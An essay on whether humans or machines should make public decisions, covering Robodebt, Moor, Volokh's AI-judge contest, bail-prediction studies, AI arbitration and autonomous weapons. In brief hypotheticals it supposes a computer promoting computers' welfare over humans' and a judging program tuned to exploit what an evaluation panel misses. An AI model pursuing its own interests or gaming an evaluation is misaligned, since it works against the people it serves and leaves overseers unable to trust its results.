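A harder objection to the whole view is that organisations already answer for decisions that nobody senior has seen. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of officials she has never met, and a company pays when one of its drivers runs somebody over. If a ministry can answer for its staff, perhaps it can answer for its software in the same way. BTW Media notes that Australian social security legislation already provides for computer-made decisions under the control of the Secretary, the department's most senior official.

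In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do. Even the definition of accountability that Engin and colleagues use allows "a human agent or institution" to bear responsibility, which would include a ministry.

Part of the reply is that staff also answer for themselves. An official can refuse an unlawful instruction, tell a journalist about it, or lose her job for obeying it. A ministry that replaces her with a program loses one of the people who might have objected. It may also lose control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats the government as a principal and the AI as its agent, as economists do with an owner and a manager. A principal usually knows less about the work than its agent does,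 and AI widens the gap. Outside suppliers also limit what the government can change, and once experienced staff leave, it may be unable to take the work back.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model of humans and AI agents working together, that accountability fails once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold. Writers on autonomous weapons call a similar failure a responsibility gap. But the proof does not rule out compensation, because a legislature can make a ministry pay for harm even if nobody could have prevented it.

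But compensation does not assign blame, and the Robodebt settlement came out of public funds. Holmes referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption commission, which reported in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* finds it unclear whether they will suffer more than damage to their reputations.

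The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as minister and later became prime minister. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, Morrison welcomed the finding and said ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice.

This is awkward for both sides. Humans held every position from the department to the voters, and very little blame reached any of them, but the inquiries did have somebody to investigate. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the new settlement after the Royal Commission had brought out fresh evidence. The case concerned, among other things, misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. If an AI had devised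 averaging by itself and nobody had noticed, the victims could still have got their money back, but they would have found it much harder to show that any official knew or was reckless.

A ministry can therefore compensate people for its machine's mistakes much as it does for its staff's. To answer for the machine in the fuller sense, it needs an official who understands the system, can stop it or change its decisions, and could lose her job if she fails to do so when she should. One such official could cover many routine decisions, whereas Engin and colleagues demand a human in every case. Their demand is easier to defend when the decision is as hard to reverse as a prison sentence.

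Australia has not clearly secured even the weaker arrangement. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes newer assessment systems in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. A minister can apologise for such a system and compensate people for its errors, but no one who hears an appeal can make a different decision.

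## The view that the better decision-maker should decide

Those who think the better decision-maker should decide object to any fixed rule that keeps a judge in charge when a program would wrongly jail fewer people. They would compare humans and machines one task at a time and give each task to whichever does it better. (The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued along these lines that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.)

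### Moor's exception

The philosopher James Moor gave an early and careful statement of the view in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that how well a computer can do a given intellectual job is an empirical question. For most jobs, nobody yet knew the answer in 1979.

The evidence that a decision-maker is competent depends on the job. Betting on horses has what Moor called clear standards, because a horse either wins or doesn't. A long record of winners proves a bettor competent even if he can't explain a single choice. Grading essays has fuzzy standards. Nobody can count a professor's correct grades, so people have to judge her competence by her reasons. Moor thought computers could pass that test too. MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules for treating bacterial infections, could explain how it reached its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts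 accepted 75% of its recommended treatments.

Moor thought Weizenbaum confused a lack of information with a lack of competence when he objected to computer judges. A computer never has a bacterial infection, Moor argued, but it may be very good at treating one. He could imagine a computer that justified its rulings with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. He accepted that perhaps no computer ever would, but he thought Weizenbaum had not shown that it was impossible.

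Moor then rejected three general limits on computers. The first was that they should not make any decision humans want to make. This would stop a computer from choosing which shoe people put on first, but it would also block a medical program that saved many more lives than doctors did. The second was that computers should not make decisions humans make more competently. Moor argued that some work is so dull or dangerous that it is better to accept a machine that does it slightly worse. The third was that humans must always be able to override the computer. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, there would be a good case for not letting people take over.

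His one exception was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them have priority. We judge a decision-maker by how well it serves our goals, he argued, and by definition there is no further goal by which to judge the choice of ultimate ones. A computer that decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of humans might do so very competently. The exception therefore follows from the rest of his view, since decision-makers' competence cannot be compared without a standard.

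Moor thought the exception would exclude little, because humans rarely change their basic goals. But it also covers priorities, which officials set all the time. A bail judge, for example, weighs a defendant's freedom against the risk to other people. A program can estimate that risk, but as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, somebody still has to make the normative choice of whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending counts as high. Johnson (2025) goes further in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, arguing that values are so intertwined with computer decisions that we cannot keep computers from choosing them.

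Bail is fairly easy for Moor, because a legislature can set the threshold once and let a program apply it to everyone. Humans then decide the threshold but not the individual cases. Child custody is harder because a judge may have to decide during the case how much a stable home counts against time with a father, if nobody settled that beforehand. Moor's exception then seems to reserve the custody decision itself for humans. This puts him close to Engin and colleagues, who would reserve for humans any moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. But Moor doesn't claim that machines lack feeling, and he would presumably stop reserving the decision for humans if people ever agreed on the priorities.

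### A contest for judges

Most of a judge's work has fuzzy standards, so it is hard to say what doing it better would mean. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposed a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges would each write opinions in ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would rate the opinions without knowing which were the program's. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge, however it reached its results, since average judges are the ones it would replace.

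The panel would judge an opinion by whether it persuaded them. Volokh chose persuasion because lawyers disagree about which rulings are correct or wise, but each can say whether an argument convinced her. Under this test, an AI judge would also be only a little harder to build than an AI advocate. The program would draft the best opinion it could for every possible outcome, estimate which was the most persuasive, and issue that one. For disputed facts, he wanted a different test, in which the contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, for example because conclusive evidence turned up later.

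Courts would first use the program to draft opinions. If judges almost never needed to change the drafts, and the program also passed the contest, Volokh would promote it to judge, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs once she becomes a partner. He accepts that this would generally require amending constitutions.

Persuasiveness is an imperfect test of an opinion because a good advocate can write a convincing one for the wrong side, and Volokh's program routinely does so before choosing among its drafts. He answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, and asks what more one could want from an opinion than their acceptance. But an opinion should also be faithful to the record, and one that omits an awkward precedent may persuade a panel that doesn't look for it. Human judges write such opinions too, so a single contest between them and the program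 is still fair. But developers who keep improving a program until it wins may teach it what the panel tends to miss, which no human judge has time to learn so thoroughly. Researchers have since run experiments with AI judges, though how well a program does depends partly on what the experimenters count as good judging.

### A right to a good machine

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considered four possible grounds for such a right against the state and found each too weak to support it in general.

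Huq considered four grounds for requiring a human decision. The first was accuracy, but he thought machines would often make fewer errors on tasks that both humans and machines can do. The second was a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq observed that an American defendant usually takes part through a lawyer, so the law protects her choice of a representative more than her personal involvement. The third was that the state owes people a reasoned decision about them as individuals. He replied that a program's designers supply reasons early, when they choose its data and aims, and that humans also generalise. The last was the effect on society. Requiring humans may slow the use of state power, such as armed drones, but he thought there were more reliable ways to restrain a government than hoping that individuals would insist on their rights.

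Huq suggested a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. By this he meant that the program must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, in which a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the people it rates at 10% go on to offend. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a demand for better decisions, whether from humans or machines.

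Equality is the hardest part to define. Huq notes that the common measures of false alarms generally cannot all be equal across groups at once, so a program that is fair to Black and white defendants on one measure will be unfair on another. Using human judges instead does not remove this conflict.

His proposal also leaves a gap in protection while the machines are still bad, and in 2020 he thought many government systems were. He describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost the chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A better program might have helped Taylor, but she needed somebody to check the one that had rejected her. Until a government can show that its program is well calibrated, the people it rejects have a strong claim to a human review.

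Huq's conclusion is also narrower than his argument against human decisions might suggest. He would not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict or where a decision has an ethical component, which he thinks rules out much of what courts do. In 2020 this was partly a technical point, because the programs he had in mind had to be trained on a single outcome. Language models have weakened that point because they can produce arguments about ethics without such an outcome, though it is still unclear how anyone would measure whether those arguments are good.

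### The argument from noise

Two people who commit the same crime can get very different sentences because they had different judges. This variation is called *noise*, and it differs from *bias*, which pushes decisions in one direction.

Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 24 months, and half the judges give 12 months while the other half give 36. The average is exactly right, so the judges as a group have no bias, but every burglar gets a year too much or too little. A common measure of total error is the average of the squared errors, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance:

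average squared error = bias² + variance

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. For these judges it is 0 + 144. A program that gave every burglar 30 months would be biased, but its error would be 36 + 0, which is far lower.

Under this rule, all the burglars would serve six months too long. The formula counts a year too many as no worse than a year too few, although criminal law treats it as worse. But the example still explains why a crude, consistent rule can come closer to the right answer than a group of experienced people.

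Whether it does so in court depends on why judges differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X is what the records contain, such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U is useful information that the records leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, including the effects of tiredness. Replacing the judge removes both U and ε. If U is worth little, the noise argument is strong. If it is worth a lot, some of what looks like noise comes from judges noticing real differences between defendants. (A legislature can also reduce noise without a machine, by giving judges narrower sentencing guidelines.)

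### The New York bail study

Bail is a good test case because the decision depends on a prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges in New York City decide whether to release a defendant by predicting whether he would fail to appear in court.

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They used records of some 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and built a program that ranked defendants by risk. In one simulation, using this ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" in these figures mostly meant missing a court date, though the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent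 crime. They reported that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

The main difficulty was that nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around part of this problem because cases reached judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The program can pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and because all 90 went free, the records show what each of them did. If the remaining 80 behave better than the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than she did.

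This works only for jailing more people. To claim that a court could safely jail 41.9% fewer, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, then check how far unrecorded differences might change the result. The 41.9% figure, the more attractive of the two headline figures, therefore depends heavily on how useful the information was that the judge had and the program lacked.

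Later work supports a more modest claim. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. The true share could be higher, but the estimate does not show that a program would outperform all the judges.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of some 1,900 bail hearings, the judge received a recommendation from a simple risk score based on age and criminal history. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge. The trial shows that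 some machines make worse decisions than the judge, so whether a machine is the better decision-maker depends on which machine it is. It doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, whose program was more sophisticated, and the results for a language model from 2024 are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the field and found that comparisons between humans and algorithms had mixed results. Most of the tools in use are old-fashioned statistical scores, and the only deployed machine-learning system they could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board. The scores are also only moderately good at prediction. In studies of six pretrial tools, a defendant who went on to offend or abscond got a higher score than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

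Yale Scientific reported that New York's bail reform of January 2020 let most people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Legislators had decided that risk should not determine whether these people went free. Moor wanted humans to set priorities of this sort, and a more accurate prediction of risk would not have settled this one.

### What a reservation costs

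Where a machine makes better decisions, keeping humans in charge can do harm. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective program for locating its dangerous lead water pipes but dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. People then chose where to dig, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Each unnecessary hole used time and money that could have gone to a house that still had a bad pipe.

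Even small differences in error rates matter when there are many cases. If officials get ten cases in a hundred wrong and a program gets seven wrong, a law that reserves a million cases a year for officials causes 30,000 extra errors a year. A man whom a judge wrongly jails will probably never learn that a program would have released him, but if a program wrongly jails him, he knows what to complain about. The public is therefore likely to press for reserving decisions for officials even when this does harm.

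Human courts can also be slow. Morrison's *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2020) describes American courts with heavily overloaded dockets and cases that go on for years. Volokh expects AI judges to be quicker and much cheaper, which would open the courts to people who can't afford them now. A tenant who can't afford to sue over a deposit may otherwise get no decision at all, so even a machine somewhat worse than a judge could help her. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, whom officials and neighbours often look down on, might also feel less humiliated dealing with a program than with a person.

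A legislature can reduce the delay by hiring more judges, and supporters of human judges should be willing to pay for them. If a legislature reserves decisions for humans but doesn't provide enough people to make them, some people will have nobody to decide their case.

### When nobody agrees what "better" means

In Flint, digging up the pipe showed who was right, but no such check exists for a prison sentence. One judge gives a burglar two years to deter others, while another gives him probation so that he can keep his job, and the two may agree about every fact and forecast. In a custody case, nobody ever sees how the child would have done with the other parent. Even if the parents could see this, they might disagree about whether a happier childhood with worse schooling was the better outcome.

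Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions do not show that machines would do better. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which comparisons between humans and machines neglect.

Volokh's panel is meant to deal with this problem, since its members can vote without agreeing on a theory of justice. But a liberal panel and a conservative one may pick different programs. Volokh accepts this and suggests that elected politicians could choose, as they do with many American judges now. That would be workable, but the winning program would be "better" only in the sense that the people in power preferred it, which is a weaker reason to replace a judge than a lower error rate.

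The standard for judging who decides better may also change once machines are in use. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, argue that AI adjudication will change what lawyers and the public value in a court, especially where they now prize discretionary moral judgment. People who grow used to fast, uniform rulings may come to think that justice consists mostly of speed and uniformity. They would then rate the machine as the better judge by a standard that its use had helped to establish.

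The view that the better decision-maker should decide is distinctive only if its defenders measure the quality of a decision without regard to who made it. If they stretch "better" to include mercy, a fair hearing and a judge who answers for her mistakes, even people who want to reserve a decision for humans could accept the view, by saying that humans are better in this sense.

If nobody can tell whether a program or a judge sentences burglars better, that uncertainty doesn't prove that the human should decide. The choice between them has to rest on some other ground, such as the need for somebody to answer for the sentence.

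### The same mistake everywhere

A harsh judge harms the people who come before her, but a flaw in a program that a whole country uses can harm everyone in the same position, as income averaging did in Robodebt. Volokh would have several companies design AI judges separately and require a panel of these programs to agree on questions of fact, either unanimously or by a large majority.

This helps only to the extent that the programs make different mistakes. If three programs each err in 5% of cases, independently, at least two will be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. If they all learned the same mistake from the same law reports, all three will be wrong in the same 5% of cases, and their agreement will make the error look more convincing. Commercial language models learn from much the same public text, so shared mistakes are a serious possibility.

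Repetition does have one advantage. Engineers can correct a shared error everywhere at once, which nobody can do with five hundred judges, and a court can then reopen the affected cases. But someone has to be looking for the error and have the power to act on it. The tribunal in Robodebt lacked that power.

The law might also stop developing if programs decided cases. In 1932 the House of Lords held in *Donoghue v Stevenson* that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, although she had not bought the bottle. A program built to predict rulings from earlier cases might well have decided against her. Huq adds that a program may refine how it classifies cases without publishing a new rule that people can follow. He does not think this justifies an individual right to a human decision, since a legal system could find other ways to revise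 and publish its rules.

Volokh's AI judge is less exposed to the problem than a program of that kind, because it has to persuade its readers and may use a new argument to do it. Volokh would also replace AI judges about every three years, so that each new panel could choose programs that suit current values. He suggests staggered eighteen-year terms for the highest court's panel members, to protect that court from passing moods. He points out that human judges also tend to preserve the values they grew up with.

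Volokh concedes that AI might eventually leave no retired human judges or lawyers to serve on the panel, but he expects that some scholars and activists would still know the law well enough. They would have to recognise when a persuasive opinion supports a bad ruling, without ever having decided a case.

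## The view that people may choose a machine for themselves

The fourth view lets the people in a case choose whether a human or a machine judges it. Supporters of the other views, whether they care most about mercy, accountability or accuracy, would apply one answer to everybody. On the fourth view, a tenant suing over her deposit has a right to a human judge, but she may *waive* it, or knowingly give it up.

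This view is attractive because people who disagree about machines don't have to convince each other. A defendant who wants a person to hear him can insist on one, and a builder who only wants his invoice settled can choose a machine's faster ruling. The law already lets people waive many protections. Patients may refuse treatment that would save them, and defendants may plead guilty and forgo a trial. But nobody can sell herself into slavery, and most democracies forbid citizens to sell their votes. Supporters of the fourth view have to show that people can give up the right to a human decision.

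In February 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), Vos still counted the question of when people may consent to a machine's judgment among several "knotty, even existential, questions". By August he had an answer. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, his Sydney lecture, argued that people should keep their right to a human judicial decision unless they freely give it up with full information. He saw no reason of principle to stop competent businesses from agreeing to a machine in private arbitration. Since he would also require legislation for the public courts, the litigant's consent is for him necessary but not enough. (Whether the right to an independent tribunal itself demands a human is a separate question.)

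His example of machine decisions that people already accept is eBay's dispute system, which he said gives an answer within 24 hours. He also said that 90% of the disputes involve no human, but qualified this with "we are told." In many of these, the seller presumably agreed to a refund, so software may decide far fewer contested claims than that figure suggests. eBay shows that people will put up with machine decisions when the stakes are small and they have little use for a judge, as when a £15 phone case never arrives. It is weaker evidence of informed consent, since most users probably accept the terms, including the dispute procedure, without reading them.

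### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association offers a more deliberate choice. It launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The Association trained it on past construction awards.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The claimant pays $2,500 and files online, and the respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the Association refunds the fee and, where the parties' contract already requires arbitration with the Association, moves the case to its ordinary procedure. If the respondent agrees, the two sides file their evidence and arguments in turn. The program summarises them, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The program also picks a human arbitrator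 from the Association's list, then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it, but can afterwards correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

Vos could not tell whether the service was limited to claims of up to $25,000 or $50,000. The first version of the rules, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), states no limit, and neither does the current version.

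Few people seem to have used it. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the program had not produced a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to it. Yet Bridget McCormack, the Association's chief executive, had said that requests were flooding in, according to *SB 574* (2026), a briefing for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Both statements may be true, because one side's request isn't enough to start a case. The Association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures probably began as estimates, since Quinn Emanuel quoted them while reporting no awards.

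What the parties agree to is also less clear than it should be. Under the rules, they consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews and finalises. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a page for prospective users, says that the tool makes no case decisions on its own and that a human always decides the outcome. It also says that the parties never see the program's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They can therefore confirm that a human signed the award, but they can't find out whether the arbitrator signed the draft unchanged after ten minutes. The Association could help by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft's result.

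### Agreeing to a human and getting a machine

Consent can also fail when people choose a human to decide but suspect that a machine did. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced the job to AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued the 29-page decision over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments. It also reports that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

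LaPaglia's lawyers pointed to statements in the award that nobody had put in evidence, such as one about horror elements on the children's gaming platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written that paragraph, and it answered that the awkward, repetitive phrasing suggested so. This is poor evidence, because people also write that way. Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer for filing citations that AI had invented.

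The legal argument was stronger than the evidence. The contract required "a neutral arbitrator" who would give written reasons, and courts had cancelled awards before when an arbitrator let somebody else decide. But the judge never ruled on the argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that she dismissed the case in December 2025 because the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for bringing such a claim in federal court.

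A Quebec court did address the question in 2026, in a judgment that Sookman (2026) reproduces in large part in translation. A care provider had claimed some C$1.2 million from the public health service, and the arbitrator had rejected the claim as too late. None of the legal authorities on which he based his reasoning existed, and the judge inferred that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The court held that a decision-maker's own reasons are part of what makes a ruling legitimate, which answers the objection that he might have reached the decision alone and used a program only to write it up. It cancelled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

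The ruling fits the fourth view well, since the court held that people who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide. By the same reasoning, people who choose a machine should be able to have it decide. But the court also worried that AI cannot exercise discretion and that machine decisions might weaken public trust in justice, and an agreement between two parties does not remove either worry.

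California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) makes no exception for parties who want them to. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) read a January draft of the bill as ruling out the Association's AI arbitrator in California. Legislators later dropped some of the stricter wording, including a ban on handing over any task that might influence the decision. The Association can argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they decide every case themselves, but this is harder to accept because it calls the AI's draft a preliminary decision in its rules.

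The ban may also conflict with federal law. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton warns that the Act may override a blanket state ban. Another professor, Amy Schmitz, doubts that courts would enforce an award no human had signed, even if both parties had agreed to it. Vos sees a similar risk abroad, because a court may refuse to enforce a foreign award that offends public policy.

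### A machine today or a human in two years

Vos's rule is harder to apply to people who need the money than to two construction firms whose lawyers can protect their interests. In Durham, Vos suggested that injured people might prefer an AI's figure for their damages to waiting two years for a similar one from a judge.

Suppose a judge would award a woman £4,000, but each month of waiting costs her £100 in interest on what she has borrowed. If the ruling takes two years, the award is worth only £1,600 to her. She would do better to accept any immediate machine ruling that paid her more than £1,600, even if that was less than half of what she was owed. We would learn almost nothing from her choice about whether she trusted the machine.

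Defenders of the choice can say that she would be worse off without it. That is true if the wait is fixed, but the wait depends on how many judges the government pays for. If most claimants take the machine, ministers have less reason to hire judges, and the wait for a human may grow to four years. Nearly everyone will then choose the machine, and ministers can say that this is what the public wants. Vos predicted in Edinburgh that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" once people saw how much quicker and cheaper machines were. He was referring to routine cases, and people reasonably accept many things without much thought. But automatic acceptance is hard to reconcile with his demand that people understand what they lose by giving up a human judge.

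The privacy group Oakland Privacy told California legislators that consent is "somewhat irrelevant" for people in a lawsuit, because their circumstances already put them under some coercion. The group was discussing lawyers who enter clients' personal details into chatbots, but the point applies at least as well to the choice of a judge.

Requiring both sides to agree creates a different problem. A landlord who has kept a deposit unlawfully gains from every month of delay, so he will refuse the machine, and the tenant who wanted it must wait. A legislature could let the tenant choose the machine without his agreement and give him an appeal to a human, but he would still face a decision by a machine he had not accepted. That may be fair for small claims. Lord Briggs, a senior British judge, has suggested that there might be a threshold below which litigants would let AI decide, and called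 this a matter for democratic debate (Wiggin's *AI and Justice* summarises his speech). If parliament imposes such a threshold, the machine's decision rests on parliament's authority rather than the litigant's consent.

Consent can also become a formality. European law gives people a right not to face a decision that a machine makes alone, but explicit consent is one of the exceptions. Vos (2024), in *AI and the GDPR*, imagined councils, Amazon and pension authorities asking for this consent every time they contacted anyone, just as websites ask people "20 times a day" to accept cookies. A court could add the same request to its claim form, though Vos was not writing about courts. Amazon's customers could avoid the request by shopping elsewhere, but people who need a state pension have only one place to apply.

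Under the current rules, the respondent is asked to agree once there is a claim, but employers and shops could collect consent earlier, in the contract. According to Bloomberg Government, the Association expects to extend its program to consumer and employment disputes, and lawyers for workers already think arbitration favours employers. A worker who accepted an AI arbitrator in her employment contract would give up a human hearing, perhaps years before she knew what the dispute was about.

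### People who never agreed

Some decisions affect people who have not agreed to let a machine make them. Two parents might both prefer a program to decide where their six-year-old daughter lives, perhaps because each thinks judges favour the other. They can waive their own claims to a human hearing, but not hers. English courts do not treat parents' agreements about a child as final, since the child's welfare comes first. The daughter is too young to give informed consent, and a guardian who consented for her would have to show that using the machine was good for her, which depends on how well it decides.

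Public judgments also bind people who had no part in the case. Later courts applied *Donoghue v Stevenson* to such people, and two litigants cannot consent on their behalf. The simplest remedy is for machine rulings to settle only the parties' dispute without setting a precedent, as arbitration awards generally do. In Edinburgh, Vos expected humans to remain crucial to developing legal principles.

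That remedy would not help if almost everybody chose the machine. Judges can develop the law only in the cases that reach them, and a program trained on past awards needs people to keep making new ones. The law could therefore stop developing even if each pair of litigants had good reason to prefer the quick ruling. A legislature might want to keep some cases with human judges for this reason, even when both parties would prefer the machine.

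Consent cannot justify letting a machine select targets in war, because nobody asks the targets whether they would prefer a human to do it. A volunteer soldier has not agreed to the enemy's choice of weapons, even if he accepted the risk of being killed when he enlisted. Conscripts and nearby civilians did not accept even that risk. Governments can consent to rules of war by treaty, but a treaty gives the people under fire no choice. An unconscious patient who left no instructions is in a similar position, though other patients may be able to choose how they die. For people who cannot choose, a legislature has to decide on other grounds whether to require a human.

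### What would make a waiver real

Where consent can count, the person must be realistically able to choose a human, not just given a box to tick on a form. The court should therefore charge no more for a judge than for the machine, or at least waive the difference for people who can't afford it, and it should set a maximum wait. If it cannot offer a human hearing within, say, six months, it should not treat a claimant's choice of the machine as proof of free consent. It might still offer the machine as an emergency measure, with a right to reopen the case before a judge later.

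"Fully informed" also needs a definition. People need to know how often the program goes wrong in cases like theirs, in whose favour it errs, who built it, and what a human will check. They should get this information after the dispute arises, when they have a reason to read it. The definition cannot require each party to know how the machine will rule, because the losing side would refuse. The Association's Resolution Simulator comes close to this problem, because it predicts an outcome from one party's submission, and a party who dislikes the forecast can decline the AI arbitrator.

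An appeal to a human is probably the most useful protection. Vos thought in Durham that it would make a machine's assessment of damages more attractive, though in Sydney he left open whether every case should keep one. An appeal lets people try the machine without having to accept its decision as final. This matters because they may not understand what they gave up until they lose. The Association's binding procedure has no appeal to a human, although its rules let the parties agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

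Appeals cost money, and if every loser appealed, the queue for judges would return. But if a quarter of 1,000 losing parties appealed, a court would hear 250 cases instead of 1,000. A fee refunded after a successful appeal would discourage hopeless appeals, though poor litigants shouldn't have to pay it in advance. The judge must also be able to re-examine the evidence and decide differently. Otherwise the appeal produces only a second machine decision, as with Australia's newer welfare assessments, even though the litigant accepted the first partly because a human was promised on appeal.

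## Lethal force: does it matter whether a human or a machine decides to kill?

An *autonomous weapon*, once somebody activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A simple example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a fenced strip. The people it fires at never agreed to its use, so governments have to decide on their behalf whether to allow it.

Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, and that machines sent in their place would kill six. People who think the dispute is only about performance would see no reason to forbid the machines. Anyone who would still forbid them owes an explanation to the four additional civilians who would die because of the ban.

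Many objections to autonomous weapons don't address whether it matters that a machine, rather than a human, decides to kill. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, lists hacking, biased systems and software bugs among the dangers. These are good reasons for caution, but each would weaken if the machines improved.

### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expected robots to obey the laws of war more often than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and if he waits, he may die. A robot can wait, because its army loses only a machine if the car explodes. It also wouldn't kill out of revenge. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a software component that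 would check each planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them.

He also pointed out that the human standard is not very high. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

Arkin is convincing about fear and revenge, but these explain only some of soldiers' killings of civilians. Other civilians die because nobody could tell they were civilians. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats, or a fighter looking for somebody to surrender to. The governor can block an attack on the farmer only if the machine has already recognised him as a farmer. Machines now recognise images far better than they did in 2009, so they may eventually manage this. But enemies will work hard to fool them, a problem that programs for sorting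 personal photographs don't face.

To settle the matter, researchers would need records of similar attacks by soldiers and by machines, and independent investigators would have to establish who had died and whether they were fighting. These records would be hard to get because armies keep their data secret. Commanders would also probably send machines where they work best, which would make the machines look better than they are. No army assigns attacks at random, the way New York's courts more or less assign defendants to judges. Exercises could provide part of the answer by putting soldiers and machines through the same scenes, with actors playing fighters, farmers, and wounded men trying to surrender. A machine that did worse than the soldiers in these exercises shouldn't replace them, and one that did better would still have to be shown to work against a real enemy.

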